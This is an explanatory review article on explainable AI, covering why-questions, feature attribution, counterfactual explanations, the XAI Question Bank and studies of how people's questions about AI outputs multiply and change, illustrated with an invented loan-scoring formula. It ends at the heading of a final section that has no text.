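# Why people's questions about AI explanations are multiple, changing and dependent on one another, and how to design for them

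## Explanations as answers to questions

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its methods deal with predictive models. A predictive model is a function that takes inputs about a case, such as a person's age and income, and returns a number. The number may estimate a price, a medical risk or the chance that a borrower will repay. A computer usually learns the function from records of past cases. Where an organisation needs a yes or a no, it sets a threshold. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes loan decisions in terms of a function that gives each applicant a score and a threshold that turns the score into approval or refusal.

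The example is an invented bank whose model uses three inputs: yearly income in thousands, the number of missed payments on the applicant's record, and debt payments as a percentage of income (the debt ratio).

Score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 8 × missed payments − 0.2 × debt ratio

The bank approves anyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, two missed payments and a debt ratio of 30. The score is 40 + 20 − 16 − 6 = 38, so the bank refuses the loan.

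An explanation can cover the whole model or only this one refusal. A global explanation describes how the model treats cases in general. Here, the weights in the formula are a global explanation, because they show that a missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 8 points. A local explanation covers a single output, here the score of 38.

The bank's formula is short enough to read, so the formula itself is a complete global explanation. But many models in use combine hundreds of decision trees or are neural networks with millions of internal values, and nobody can understand them by inspecting the parts. Researchers therefore rely on explanation methods, which are procedures that compute an explanation from a model. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) gives the example of fitting a small decision tree to imitate a large model. Most such methods only approximate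 the original model, so they can miss unusual cases or even misdescribe what the model computes.

### Why an explanation is an answer

Philosophers and psychologists studied explanation long before anyone needed to explain a computer's output. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from that work and adopted its common definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Someone who asks a why-question takes a fact for granted and wants to know what accounts for it. For example, "Why did the bank refuse me?" presupposes the refusal.

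Such questions usually also imply a comparison. Miller argues that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. The event that happened is the fact, and the alternative is the foil. For the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice. Similarly, the refused applicant's question may mean "why refuse me rather than approve me", "why me and not my neighbour", or "why now, when the bank approved me last year".

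Not everyone accepts that every question has a foil. Miller reports the view of the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, and that answering them requires an unbroken causal story. For a complex model that story is long, whereas the answer to a contrastive question needs only the differences between fact and foil. Contrastive questions are still difficult to design for, because the person asking may never state the foil.

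Miller's definition also leaves out some things people want to know, such as how accurate a system is and what data went into it, because a list of causes doesn't answer those questions. Liao and Varshney avoid the philosophical dispute and count as an explanation any information that helps people understand the system. On that broader view, an explanation question is any question a person asks to understand an AI system or one of its outputs. How good an explanation is then depends on the question, and the two most familiar kinds of local explanation suit different questions.

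### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a reference case. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every additive method needs a reference, whether or not its users state one. Most of these methods are meant to produce shares that add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs, a property that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls completeness.

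Suppose the bank's reference case is an applicant with an income of 60, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 20. That applicant scores 40 + 30 − 0 − 4 = 66. The refused applicant scored 38, so the attribution has to divide a gap of 28 points among the inputs. In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, each input's share is exactly its weight times the difference between its actual value and its reference value (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*).

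| Input | Applicant | Reference case | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 60 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −8 | −16 |
| Debt ratio (percent) | 30 | 20 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Total | | | | −28 |

Changing the reference case into the applicant one input at a time gives the same result. Lowering the income takes the score from 66 to 56, adding two missed payments takes it to 40, and raising the debt ratio takes it to 38. The order makes no difference here because no input changes the effect of another.

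In most modern models the inputs do interact, so the order matters. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now one of the most popular explanation methods, which deals with this by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could come in. The calculation comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the inputs, which means 8 subsets for the bank's three inputs and more than a million for twenty. Practical versions therefore take samples or use the structure of a particular type of model.

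The choice of reference case can change the shares completely. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the reference values are both 0, each input gets a share of one half, but if they are 1 and 0, the second input gets the whole share. Both attributions are correct, but they answer different comparison questions. Chen and colleagues give a more troubling case, in which a model uses a person's gender and the reference value for every input is zero. Being male gets a share of 0 if the model's builders code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two versions of the model are equivalent.

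The bank's attribution thus answers the question "Why did I score 38 rather than 66?", which is narrower than "Why did you refuse me?" It doesn't include the approval threshold, which is only 22 points above the applicant's score, while the reference case is 28 points above it.

### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would change the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it to inform people about automated decisions without describing a model's internal logic. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 would have received it with £45,000. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

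In their definition of a counterfactual explanation, Wachter and colleagues hold all other variables constant and prefer the smallest change that would alter the decision. At the invented bank, each extra thousand of income adds half a point, so the missing 22 points require 44 thousand more. Both "with an income of 84 instead of 40, you would have got the loan" and "with an income of 52 and no missed payments, you would have got the loan" are correct counterfactual explanations. Which change is smaller depends on how one weighs income against missed payments, and Wachter and colleagues don't specify this. They suggest that several counterfactuals will often be more informative than one, and that the choice should take account of what the person can change, since the applicant cannot, for example, undo a payment missed last year.

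A counterfactual explanation method returns a row of changed input values. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses "counterfactual" for that changed data point and "counterfactual explanation" for the plain-language statement about it. People may draw conclusions from the statement that the changed values may not support. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant whose bank suggests raising her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will probably assume that a balance above $14,000 would also work, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. With a complicated model, either assumption can be false, and she cannot check.

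In the invented bank's model, by contrast, any income above 84 also brings approval if nothing else gets worse. The calculation holds "all other variables constant", but in practice a higher income would normally lower the debt ratio too. The advice also holds only if the bank keeps the same model until the applicant returns, an assumption that *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) makes explicit.

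### Nine types of question

A refused applicant might ask other questions besides "Why did you refuse me?" and "What should I do differently?" In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) assembled the XAI Question Bank, a list of typical explanation questions sorted into nine main types. They drew the questions from published explanation methods and extended the list through interviews with designers. The table gives a loan question for each type and the kinds of answer that Liao and Varshney match to it.

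| Type | What the person asks about | Loan question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | The model's general logic | How does the model score applicants? | Overall weights of the inputs, or a simple tree or set of rules that approximates the model |
| Why | The reason for this output | Why did I score 38? | Feature attribution, a rule that the case fits, or similar cases with the same outcome |
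| Why not | The difference from an expected or desired output | Why did the bank refuse me instead of approving me? | Counterfactual explanation, or typical cases with the other outcome |
| How to be that | Changes that would give a different output | What would I have to change to get the loan? | Counterfactual explanation, with the least effort for the person |
| How to still be this | Changes that would leave the output as it is | Which changes would still leave me without the loan? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the same output |
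| What if | The effect of one particular change | What would happen if my debt ratio fell to 20? | The model's output for the changed input, often as a plot |
| Performance | How well the model works | How often does the model turn down people who would have repaid? | Accuracy and error figures, or the uncertainty of one output |
| Data | The data behind the model | Whose past loans did the bank use to build the model? | Documentation of the data's source, size, coverage and possible biases |
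| Output | What the output means and what to do with it | What does a score of 38 mean, and what can I do with it? | A description of the system's scope and of how to use its results |

The bank's formula is enough to answer some of these questions. With a debt ratio of 20, the applicant would score 40 and still be refused. For "how to still be this", the applicant would still be refused with any income below 84 if the other inputs stayed the same. Changing only the debt ratio would not reverse the refusal either, since even a ratio of zero yields only 44 points. The formula does not help with questions about performance, data or output, which require tests of the model and the bank's records and procedures.

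"Why not" and "how to be that" are easy to confuse because a counterfactual explanation can answer both. Liao and Varshney separate them by purpose. An applicant surprised by a refusal wants to know what would have led to approval. An applicant who plans to reapply wants to know the smallest change that would lead to approval, or one within reach. Telling the surprised applicant that two missed payments lowered the score by 16 points may be enough, but someone planning to reapply needs to know about income.

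Other methods don't match questions exactly either. A decision tree that approximates the whole model mainly answers "how", but a reader can also trace one applicant's path through it to answer "why", "why not" or "what if". Liao and colleagues caution that the approximation may not hold for every individual. A tree that matches the model's decisions for most applicants could still give the wrong reason for the decision on this one.

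Explanation questions are harder to answer than a list of types suggests because they are multiple, changing and dependent on one another. One output can lead the same person to ask several questions of different types. What a person wants to know changes as they learn more about the system. Many questions are follow-ups, prompted by an earlier answer or understandable only in light of it.

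## Why one AI output raises several questions

The refused applicant might want to judge whether the score of 38 is sound, get a better score, find out where the model tends to go wrong, or contest the refusal. Each of these goals requires different information, and no single explanation method provides all of it.

The feature attribution helps the applicant judge the score, for example by asking whether two missed payments should lower it by 16 points. It also shows which entry is most worth checking before contesting the refusal. But correcting that entry would not bring approval, because even with no missed payments the score would be 40 + 20 − 6 = 54, which is 6 points below the threshold.

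A counterfactual explanation shows a rejected loan applicant what would have to change for approval, but not whether their record is accurate, how often the model rejects people who would have repaid, or how to appeal.

### What people want explanations for

Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers at IBM for the XAI Question Bank, asking what the users of their AI products wanted to understand and why. Nearly all the designers worked on different products, most of which were tools for analysis or decision support.

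Users most often wanted more evidence for a decision. One designer worked on a supply chain tool that predicted late deliveries. Its users needed to know the reason for a delay because it determined what they did next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call might solve a smaller problem. Users also wanted to know a system's limits so they could tell when to rely on it. Some wanted to adapt to the system. Clinicians, for example, asked how an AI system extracted information from their notes so they could write them differently. Others wanted to correct a system that had misread their situation.

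The purpose also affects what kind of explanation helps. Users of an analytics tool for natural resources already reasoned by analogy, and Liao and colleagues suggest that similar examples could help such users more than a description of the algorithm's logic.

Their list of purposes doesn't include contesting a decision, probably because most of these products served professionals rather than the people affected by the decisions. Those people do ask about it. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each participant heard about either an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that monitors older people's health, and could ask questions before voting on whether to adopt it. One job-seeker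 wanted to know about a right of appeal, and a counsellor asked about options for correction. Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked.

### The questions that designers reported

In the IBM interviews, which lasted 45 to 60 minutes each, the designers first named questions that users of their product would ask, then went through cards showing the prepared types of question and said whether users asked them. Liao and colleagues found 170 user questions in the interviews, of which 124 fitted the prepared types and 46 did not. They set aside 22 of those 46, such as a request for the summary of an article, because they did not apply to AI products in general. They grouped the other 24 into five new forms of question.

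Some of these additional questions were about how the system would change over time and how users could change it. Others were follow-up questions about why the system used a particular feature or piece of data, or questions about what a technical term meant. Users also wanted to know about other people's experience with the system. Non-experts often ask about terms. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) sorted the questions non-experts asked in conversations about AI explanations and counted 87 about general concepts, such as "What is a deep learning model?"

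The prepared types covered 73% of the questions, but the method may have inflated that figure. The count includes questions from the whole interview, and the cards may have prompted designers to recall questions that matched them.

The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" questions as most important and repeatedly put performance questions at the bottom, partly because users without an AI background find accuracy figures hard to interpret. They reported only three questions about hypothetical changes to the input, but users may still be interested in such changes. Few commercial products could answer these questions at the time, and people may not ask a question if they don't know it can be answered.

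The designers also gave many reasons why a type of question would come up with some products and users but not with others. Liao and colleagues sort these reasons into five factors:

- the purpose of the explanation
- the point of use, such as getting started, seeing an abnormal result or noticing a change in the system
- the type of algorithm or data
- the decision itself, including how much is at stake and how urgent and complex it is
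- the user's role, attitude, and knowledge of AI and of the field

The list of factors is meant only as a guide to where to look when studying a particular product. It doesn't establish how each factor changes the questions.

The study's main weakness is that no users took part. The designers may have remembered mainly the questions that struck them or that their product could answer, and nobody knows how many users the 170 questions represent. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of users' needs is incomplete. They add that the designers all worked for the same company, mostly on high-stakes products, where people may need explanations more. The question bank is still used. *SimXAI* (2026), for example, bases the 11 functions of a conversational explanation tool on it.

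### Questions from users themselves

In 2009, Lim and Dey had already crowdsourced questions about scenarios involving context-aware applications, which sense circumstances such as a person's location and act on them. People asked about the application's inputs and outputs, how it worked, why it did or did not do something, what it would do in other circumstances, how certain its outputs were and how they could control it. Liao and colleagues took several of the types in their question bank from this work. Lim and Dey's participants asked their own questions, but about scenarios, and daily use may raise different ones.

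Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, asked 12 art historians to think aloud for about 25 minutes while using a real AI image search tool to search museum collections for a task from their own research. The researchers did not prompt them for questions. They matched what the art historians said to the 49 questions in the bank, and wrote a new question where none fitted.

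This produced 11 new questions. Two form a new category about the user interface, covering what the system lets a person do and what a particular control does. Four concern the output, such as which museum a recommended painting comes from and why the tool shows certain images before the user has searched for anything. Two are about the effect of settings the user can change. The other three are about how updates have affected the system, whether it learns from the user's actions, and who is responsible for it.

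In this tool, usability questions such as "What does this button do?" are hard to separate from questions about the AI, because some of the controls determine how the system measures the similarity between images. Sipos and colleagues consider usability an essential part of what users need explained.

They also had trouble telling some of the bank's questions apart, and often matched the same statement to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" A question bank's length thus depends partly on how finely it divides the questions.

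### Questions about generated content

Generative AI produces content such as text or code in response to a request. For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) held nine workshops with 43 software engineers at a large technology company. Each group saw a scenario in which an AI tool translated code into another programming language, completed it, or wrote it from a plain-language description. Participants had several minutes to write down as many questions as they could, then grouped and discussed them.

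Sun and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 types, four of which were not in the question bank. The most common type, about 16% of all questions, was about what input the model can work with and how to write a request that leads to good code. Programmers have to write the input themselves, and the quality of the output depends on it, whereas a loan applicant has little reason to ask about input because the bank's form determines it.

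Participants also asked how they could control how the model works, a type of question that Lim and Dey had already found. Two types appeared in neither earlier list. One was about the model's limitations. The other was about the requirements and effects of using the system, including what hardware it needs, how much energy it consumes and whether engineers could use it in a closed-source project.

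"Why" and "why not" together ranked only seventh among the 11 types, although the IBM designers often put them at the top. One likely reason is that the engineers were imagining a tool they had just received. Sun and colleagues observed that why-questions usually arose from surprising or suspicious outputs, and people who have barely used a tool have seen few such outputs.

When a language model answers a factual question, people also want to know whether the answer is true. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) analysed participants' follow-up questions after they read such answers. Requests for sources or other evidence made up 17.5% of these questions. Another 5.5% asked for reasons or details supporting the answer, and 3.5% asked how the model had arrived at it. The last two requests are easy to confuse, but good reasons for believing an answer may have nothing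 to do with how the model produced it.

Many participants expressed doubt. In about 9.5% of the follow-up questions, they challenged the answer without giving a specific reason. In 3.5% they pointed out gaps or contradictions between the answer and its sources, and in 1.5% inconsistencies in the model's explanation, such as faulty arithmetic. Requests for sources have no close counterpart in the loan example, because the applicant can check the inputs against outside records, but no outside source can confirm that 38 is the right score.

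### Questions about actions

The bank's model only returns a number, so nobody needs to ask what it did. But when a robot has cleaned the kitchen while its owner was out, the owner may first want to know what it did. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 online participants videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions. The largest category, 21.4% of the questions, was about details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it had put in a salad. Another 12.6% were about its abilities, 10.7% were about how well the task had gone, and 9.8% were why-questions.

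Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to answer each of their questions. They gave the highest ratings to questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something or how it detected its own mistakes. These made up only 6.1% of all questions, so how often people ask a question is a poor guide to how much they care about the answer. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating, even though most research on explaining robots focuses on them.

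Software agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, probably raise similar questions, but the evidence is less direct. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. Of these, 76.1% rated audit trails that trace an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% gave the same rating to safeguards that block agents from violating policies. The executives were rating features for their organisations, and users of agents may have other concerns. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Sundar (2026) argues on conceptual grounds that agents need to explain their actions and process, their uncertainty, and coordination, and suggests that users should decide which of these explanations they see and when.

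### How many questions one person has

All these lists show that people ask many kinds of question about AI systems, but not that any one person asks many kinds. Twenty people who each asked a different question would produce a list of 20 questions. Some of the variety comes from differences between people. Wachowiak and colleagues found that people new to robots asked more about simple facts, while more experienced people were more likely to ask about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions.

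Only counting each person's questions can separate these two sources of variety. The IBM designers reported questions from users in general, Sun and colleagues pooled the questions from each workshop, and Sipos and colleagues combined the new questions from all 12 art historians. A hospital project, described in a later section, did count each clinician's questions. The studies of affected people and household robots also give enough data to calculate an average per person.

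For *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, Kuźba and Biecek (2020) built a chatbot that predicted whether someone would have survived the sinking of the Titanic. They recorded what people asked it, so the questions can be counted per conversation.

| Study | Situation | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Schmude and colleagues | Up to 30 minutes of questions about a whole system, before a vote on adopting it | About 16 questions per person |
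| Wachowiak and colleagues | A form that required a set number of questions about each of several scenes | About 19 questions per person |
| Kuźba and Biecek | Free conversation with a chatbot about a model's predictions | About 0.6 types of question per conversation |

The robot study's average mostly reflects the form, which told participants how many questions to write. Participants in the study by Schmude and colleagues could ask as many questions as they liked, but they had time set aside for asking and a decision to make. After 15 minutes, the researchers also gave them a shortened version of the XAI Question Bank. Most of the questions about data, and many about the system's technical details, came only after that. Showing people a list can therefore prompt some of the questions that researchers then record. Even so, these interviews show that a person with a reason to ask can have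 many questions about one AI system, though not necessarily about one output.

The chatbot conversations come closer to what people ask about an output without prompting, and they suggest that people ask far fewer questions. Kuźba and Biecek analysed 621 conversations, leaving out those with fewer than three messages from the user. The median was seven messages, but in many of these the user only gave information such as their age. Kuźba and Biecek counted how many conversations included each type of question. "Why" came up in 73 and "what if" in 72. The counts for all types add up to 368, so at least 253 conversations contained none of these questions.

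These figures probably understate how much people would ask about a decision that affects them. Nothing depended on the chatbot's predictions, and most of its users came from the data science community and were trying it out. The count also treats several questions of the same type as one, so a person who asked what would happen if they were older, and then if they travelled first class, adds only one to the total. Some users entered different passenger details and asked for a new prediction each time to compare outcomes, which serves the same purpose as a "what if" question. The refused applicant has more at stake and would probably ask more, but a designer cannot tell from a question bank how many of its questions that applicant will have.

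## How questions change as people learn

On the day of the refusal, the applicant may ask why the score is 38. A week later, they may ask how long a missed payment stays on the record. At the next application, they may ask why the score has fallen although nothing on the form has changed.

A person's questions can change for three reasons. The person may have learned something, from earlier answers or from using the system. The situation may have changed, for example because the person now relies every day on a tool they were only trying out before, or because the system gave a surprising output. Or the organisation may have updated the system. Several of these often happen at once, so a change in someone's questions doesn't by itself show that they have learned anything.

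### How conversation builds shared understanding

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people in conversation build common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. The process, which they call grounding, has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other then gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". They don't both believe that she has understood his question until she gives that final answer.

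Listeners can show that they have understood with a nod, continued attention or a fitting next remark. Suppose a bank employee tells the refused applicant that the debt ratio lowered the score by 2 points compared with the reference case. If the applicant asks what a debt ratio is, the employee knows that the explanation has failed and can define the term. If the applicant then asks whether paying off a car loan would help, the employee can tell that the definition worked and that the applicant now wants to know something new. Each exchange brings their beliefs closer together, and the next question builds on what they have established.

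According to Clark and Brennan, people aim for an understanding "sufficient for current purposes" rather than a complete one. An applicant who only wants to check the bank's records can stop after learning which entries matter, while someone contesting the refusal needs more. People also try to keep their joint effort low. Speakers often say something incomplete and let the listener ask for the rest, because perfecting it in advance would take more effort.

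Grounding explains why one answer leads to another question, but it only partly explains how people learn about AI. Clark and Brennan studied conversation between people, and grounding concerns whether a listener has understood what a speaker meant. The applicant could understand everything the employee says and still know little about the model. Grounding also does not predict which question the applicant will ask next.

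### How much people must know in order to ask

At a seminar on computer techniques for beginners, the psychologists Naomi Miyake and Donald Norman noticed that the beginners asked few questions and the more expert programmers asked many. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (1978), they predicted that people ask most when the level of the material matches what they already know, because people who know much less can't tell what they are missing and people who know much more have no gaps to fill.

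In one experiment, 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors learned to use one. Half of them first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a different editor. Everyone then read a manual one or two sentences at a time and said their thoughts and questions aloud. Half of the trained students and half of the untrained students got an easy manual, which used everyday language and began with concrete examples. The rest got a technical manual that began with abstract concepts. The experimenter never answered questions, so that everyone had the same information.

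Some people talk more than others. To account for this, Miyake and Norman also had all participants read the rules of an unfamiliar board game, and used the number of questions each person asked about the game to adjust the counts. The table gives the average number of questions per person, with the adjusted score in brackets.

| Group | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20.9 (2.8) | 16.2 (1.5) |
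| Trained participants | 6.5 (0.9) | 19.1 (2.2) |

Training cut the number of questions about the easy manual by more than two-thirds. On the hard manual, trained participants asked about three more questions than novices. That difference is small compared with the variation within each group (the standard deviation was about 10), and it is statistically significant only after adjusting for talkativeness. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that people ask fewer questions about easy material as they learn, and weaker evidence that learning lets them ask new questions about hard material.

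Prior knowledge may also affect how precise a question is. In *Question asking*, Van der Meij had fifth graders work out the meanings of words and let them ask for help. When the pupils had to come up with their own questions, those with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones.

Neither experiment followed the same people as they learned, but Miyake and Norman's result implies that when an explanation tool gets few questions, people may either understand the explanation or be lost. If the bank tells the applicant about attribution shares and a reference case and the applicant asks nothing, the bank does not know whether the applicant understood.

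### The same learners over several tasks

Robertson and Swartz (1987), in *Question Asking During Procedural Learning*, did follow the same people, but only through four tasks and not with an AI system. Six students learned a spreadsheet program by entering four sets of data. The researchers asked the students to talk aloud and stressed that they were most interested in questions, but said they would not answer any. The students asked 166 questions, about 28 each.

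At first, 20% of the questions were about the student's own actions, such as "What did I do wrong?" By the third task these had disappeared. Questions about plans, such as "How do I erase it?", rose from 30% in the first task to 45% in the last. Questions about how the program worked also started at 30%, but fell to 24%.

The students also changed from reacting to predicting. In the first task, most of their questions were about something that had just happened, such as "What did I press?" By the last task, they more often asked what would happen if they did something. In the loan example, a similar change would be from "Why did my score drop?" to "Would paying off my credit card raise it?" To ask the second question, a person needs some idea of what affects the score.

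Because the students did much the same task four times, a change of task is a less likely explanation for the change in their questions than in most other studies. But the six students together asked only about 40 questions per task, so one unusual student could shift the percentages. They also asked fewer questions as they went on, so the share of questions about plans could grow without the number growing. And since nobody answered their questions, the students learned from practice rather than from explanations.

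For AI systems, the claim that questions become more specific rests largely on experts' impressions. In the IBM interviews for the XAI Question Bank, one designer said that once users trust a system, "the kind of questions goes from broad to ultra-specific". For example, an applicant might first ask how the bank scores people and later ask whether a debt ratio of 20 would make up for one missed payment. But the designer was describing other people's behaviour, and linked the change to trust as well as to understanding.

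*XAIR* (2023), a framework for explaining AI in augmented reality, reports a similar remark from an expert at a workshop, who said that users' understanding may change as they learn from explanations. *XAIR* suggests that users may then be confused less often and become curious about other types of explanation, but presents this as a topic for research rather than a finding.

### From first use to daily use and failure

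Questions may also become more specific because people start using a system for real work. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for a US defence research programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) write that people tend to need to know how a system works during initial instruction and practice, and why it acted as it did in a particular case once they are using it. Someone in training may have no real case to ask about yet, so this change could happen even if they had learned nothing.

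The IBM designers described a similar sequence. They said questions about a system's data and output came up mostly early in use, while why-questions typically followed a surprising result, as they did in the workshops on AI-generated code. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) likewise argues that surprise and violated expectations trigger the need for an explanation. Mueller and colleagues also list practical questions about failures, such as "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?", among those that lead people to seek explanations.

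Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Who needs to know what, when?*, looked at the whole life of a project. They interviewed 30 people at a large technology company who worked on AI systems that process text. The interviewees described different needs at each stage:

- While building a model, developers wanted details of its inner workings to find errors and choose between versions.
- When the company demonstrated a first version, clients asked what data it had learned from, roughly how it worked and whether it complied with regulations.
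- After deployment, clients asked about outputs they had not expected and what they could do about them.

One client wanted a list of leading medical experts and asked for an explanation when names it expected were missing. A data scientist said that clients often asked whether they could change an input the model had picked out and, if not, how knowing about it would help.

Developers asked the questions at the first of these stages and clients asked them at the last, so the stages don't show how one person's questions develop. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that clients usually needed a general overview first and more detailed explanations once they saw individual outputs. But the researchers interviewed each person once and spoke to no clients or end users, so this is the company's view of what its clients wanted.

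A Norwegian hospital project shows in more detail how the situation affects questions. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following a team that was developing a system to predict an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants, and a researcher observed the clinicians for 73 hours. The developers had asked the clinicians beforehand what explanations they would need, but the clinicians couldn't say.

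For the first infant, the system gave a risk of 1%. The clinicians agreed and asked for no explanation. The system also gave the second infant a risk of 1%, but this time the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One of them asked to see what the model had seen in the video.

The developers then added a graph showing the predicted risk for each five-second stretch. With the third infant, the same clinician wondered why the risk was 8% rather than 0 or 1%. She and a colleague used the graph to find the part of the video with the higher predicted risk, where they saw a clenched fist. The clinicians largely agreed with the system about the next four infants. For the eighth, it predicted a 76% risk, but they judged the risk to be low. The clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?", and she watched the video again and assessed the infant further.

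The clinicians' questions followed their disagreements with the system more closely than the number of infants they had seen. After a single case, they went from asking no questions to requesting an explanation, which left little time to learn about the model. The graph also let them ask about particular moments in the video, so part of the change came from the tool. Sporsem and colleagues didn't count the questions, and they can't separate these influences with three clinicians and nine infants.

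### When the system itself changes

A correct explanation can go out of date if the system keeps learning while people use it, because the range of cases the system handles well keeps changing too. Mueller and colleagues call this the moving target problem and argue that explanations must therefore cover how a system improves and adapts as well as how it works.

At the invented bank, the applicant learned that an income of 84 would be enough for approval if nothing else changed. Suppose the applicant reaches that income, but the bank has meanwhile retrained its model on recent loans. Each missed payment now subtracts 10 points instead of 8. The old model would have given 40 + 42 − 16 − 6 = 60, which is just enough. The new one gives 40 + 42 − 20 − 6 = 56, and the bank refuses the loan again.

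The applicant will probably ask what has changed since the bank named an income of 84. A new applicant with the same score would have no reason to ask this. The update raises the question only for people who know something about the earlier version, and part of what they know is now wrong.

*From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) treats users' growing experience and changes to the system as separate reasons to adapt explanations. Experienced users may want to hide some explanations, and a software update may require new ones. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* combines the two in the rule that people who have learned an explanation may not need it again unless something has changed.

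Both are arguments about design. There is some evidence that people want to know about updates. The IBM designers and the art historians who used the image search tool both raised questions about changes to a system, but neither study compared what people asked before and after an update.

### Following people over days and weeks

Much of the evidence about AI systems comes from interviews or single sessions, which cannot show how one person's questions develop. This lack of evidence is a practical problem for conversational systems, because people can come back to them. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) points out that someone may return days later and expect the system to remember everything they said. For example, an applicant who learned about the debt ratio on Monday will not want to start over on Friday.

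Mathur and Desai use scenarios adapted from earlier research to argue that people's needs shift during a conversation. In one scenario, an AI tutor gives a student the same explanation of an algebra problem for the third time. The student has misunderstood which term to isolate, and repeating the explanation doesn't help. A human tutor would notice the pattern of errors and try something else. Mathur and Desai don't measure how often people's needs shift in this way.

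They also observe that long-term studies of explanations tend to track how people's opinions of the explanations change, rather than how explanation develops over a continuing exchange. Research on chatbots in general can have the same limitation. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants used a chatbot over several sessions and increasingly found it competent and useful, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. These findings don't show whether their questions about how it worked had changed.

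*Not Just Novelty* (2024) examined how long twelve people took to become familiar with an AI workflow, which they used for ten sessions over three weeks. All of them said they began by exploring the system and trying to understand it. On average, they felt familiar with it after 4.27 sessions, or about 1.4 hours of use, and could then anticipate what it would produce. One participant never reached that point. If other systems are similar, a study with a single short session would capture only beginners' questions. But participants judged afterwards when they had become familiar, and people can feel familiar with a system without understanding it.

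*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025) lists practical difficulties of long studies, including recruiting and keeping participants and choosing what to measure. Researchers also have to fix bugs during the study. These fixes help participants but change the system, which makes it harder to attribute new questions to learning.

### Learning or a different task?

Much of this evidence could also be explained by changes in what people are doing. The applicant who asks "why" after a refusal and "how" before reapplying could ask both without learning anything in between. A change of task could also explain the differences between training and daily use, between stages of a project, and between expected and surprising predictions. Grounding is compatible with this explanation too, because a new purpose changes how much understanding people need.

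Knowledge can also change what people ask, even when the task stays the same. In Miyake and Norman's experiment, trained participants and novices read the same easy manual for the same purpose, and the novices asked about three times as many questions. It is unclear how much this effect matters when people use AI systems, where tasks, tools and models often change at the same time.

An experiment could separate the effect of people's knowledge from the effect of their situation by giving people with different knowledge the same task. Two groups would first see the same series of loan decisions made by a model, with explanations for only one group. Both groups would then see the same new refusal from the same version of the model and decide whether to contest it. If they asked different questions about the refusal, the earlier explanations would be the likely cause. Researchers could also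 show half of each group a refusal they expected and the other half a surprising one, to measure how much the situation changes the questions.

A study of how people's questions change over several weeks would need a new but comparable case at each session, with the same goal every time. It would also need newcomers who see the same cases in the same week as the returning participants. If the returning participants' questions had changed but the newcomers asked what the returning participants first asked, neither the task nor an update to the model could easily explain the difference.

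Researchers would also have to test understanding at each session, because people may stop asking questions either when they understand or when they are lost. They should record questions as people ask them. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) notes that people tend to accept an explanation when offered one, because accepting seems to have no downside. Asking them openly what they would have liked explained avoids that problem, but requires them to imagine what they might have wanted.

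## How one question depends on another

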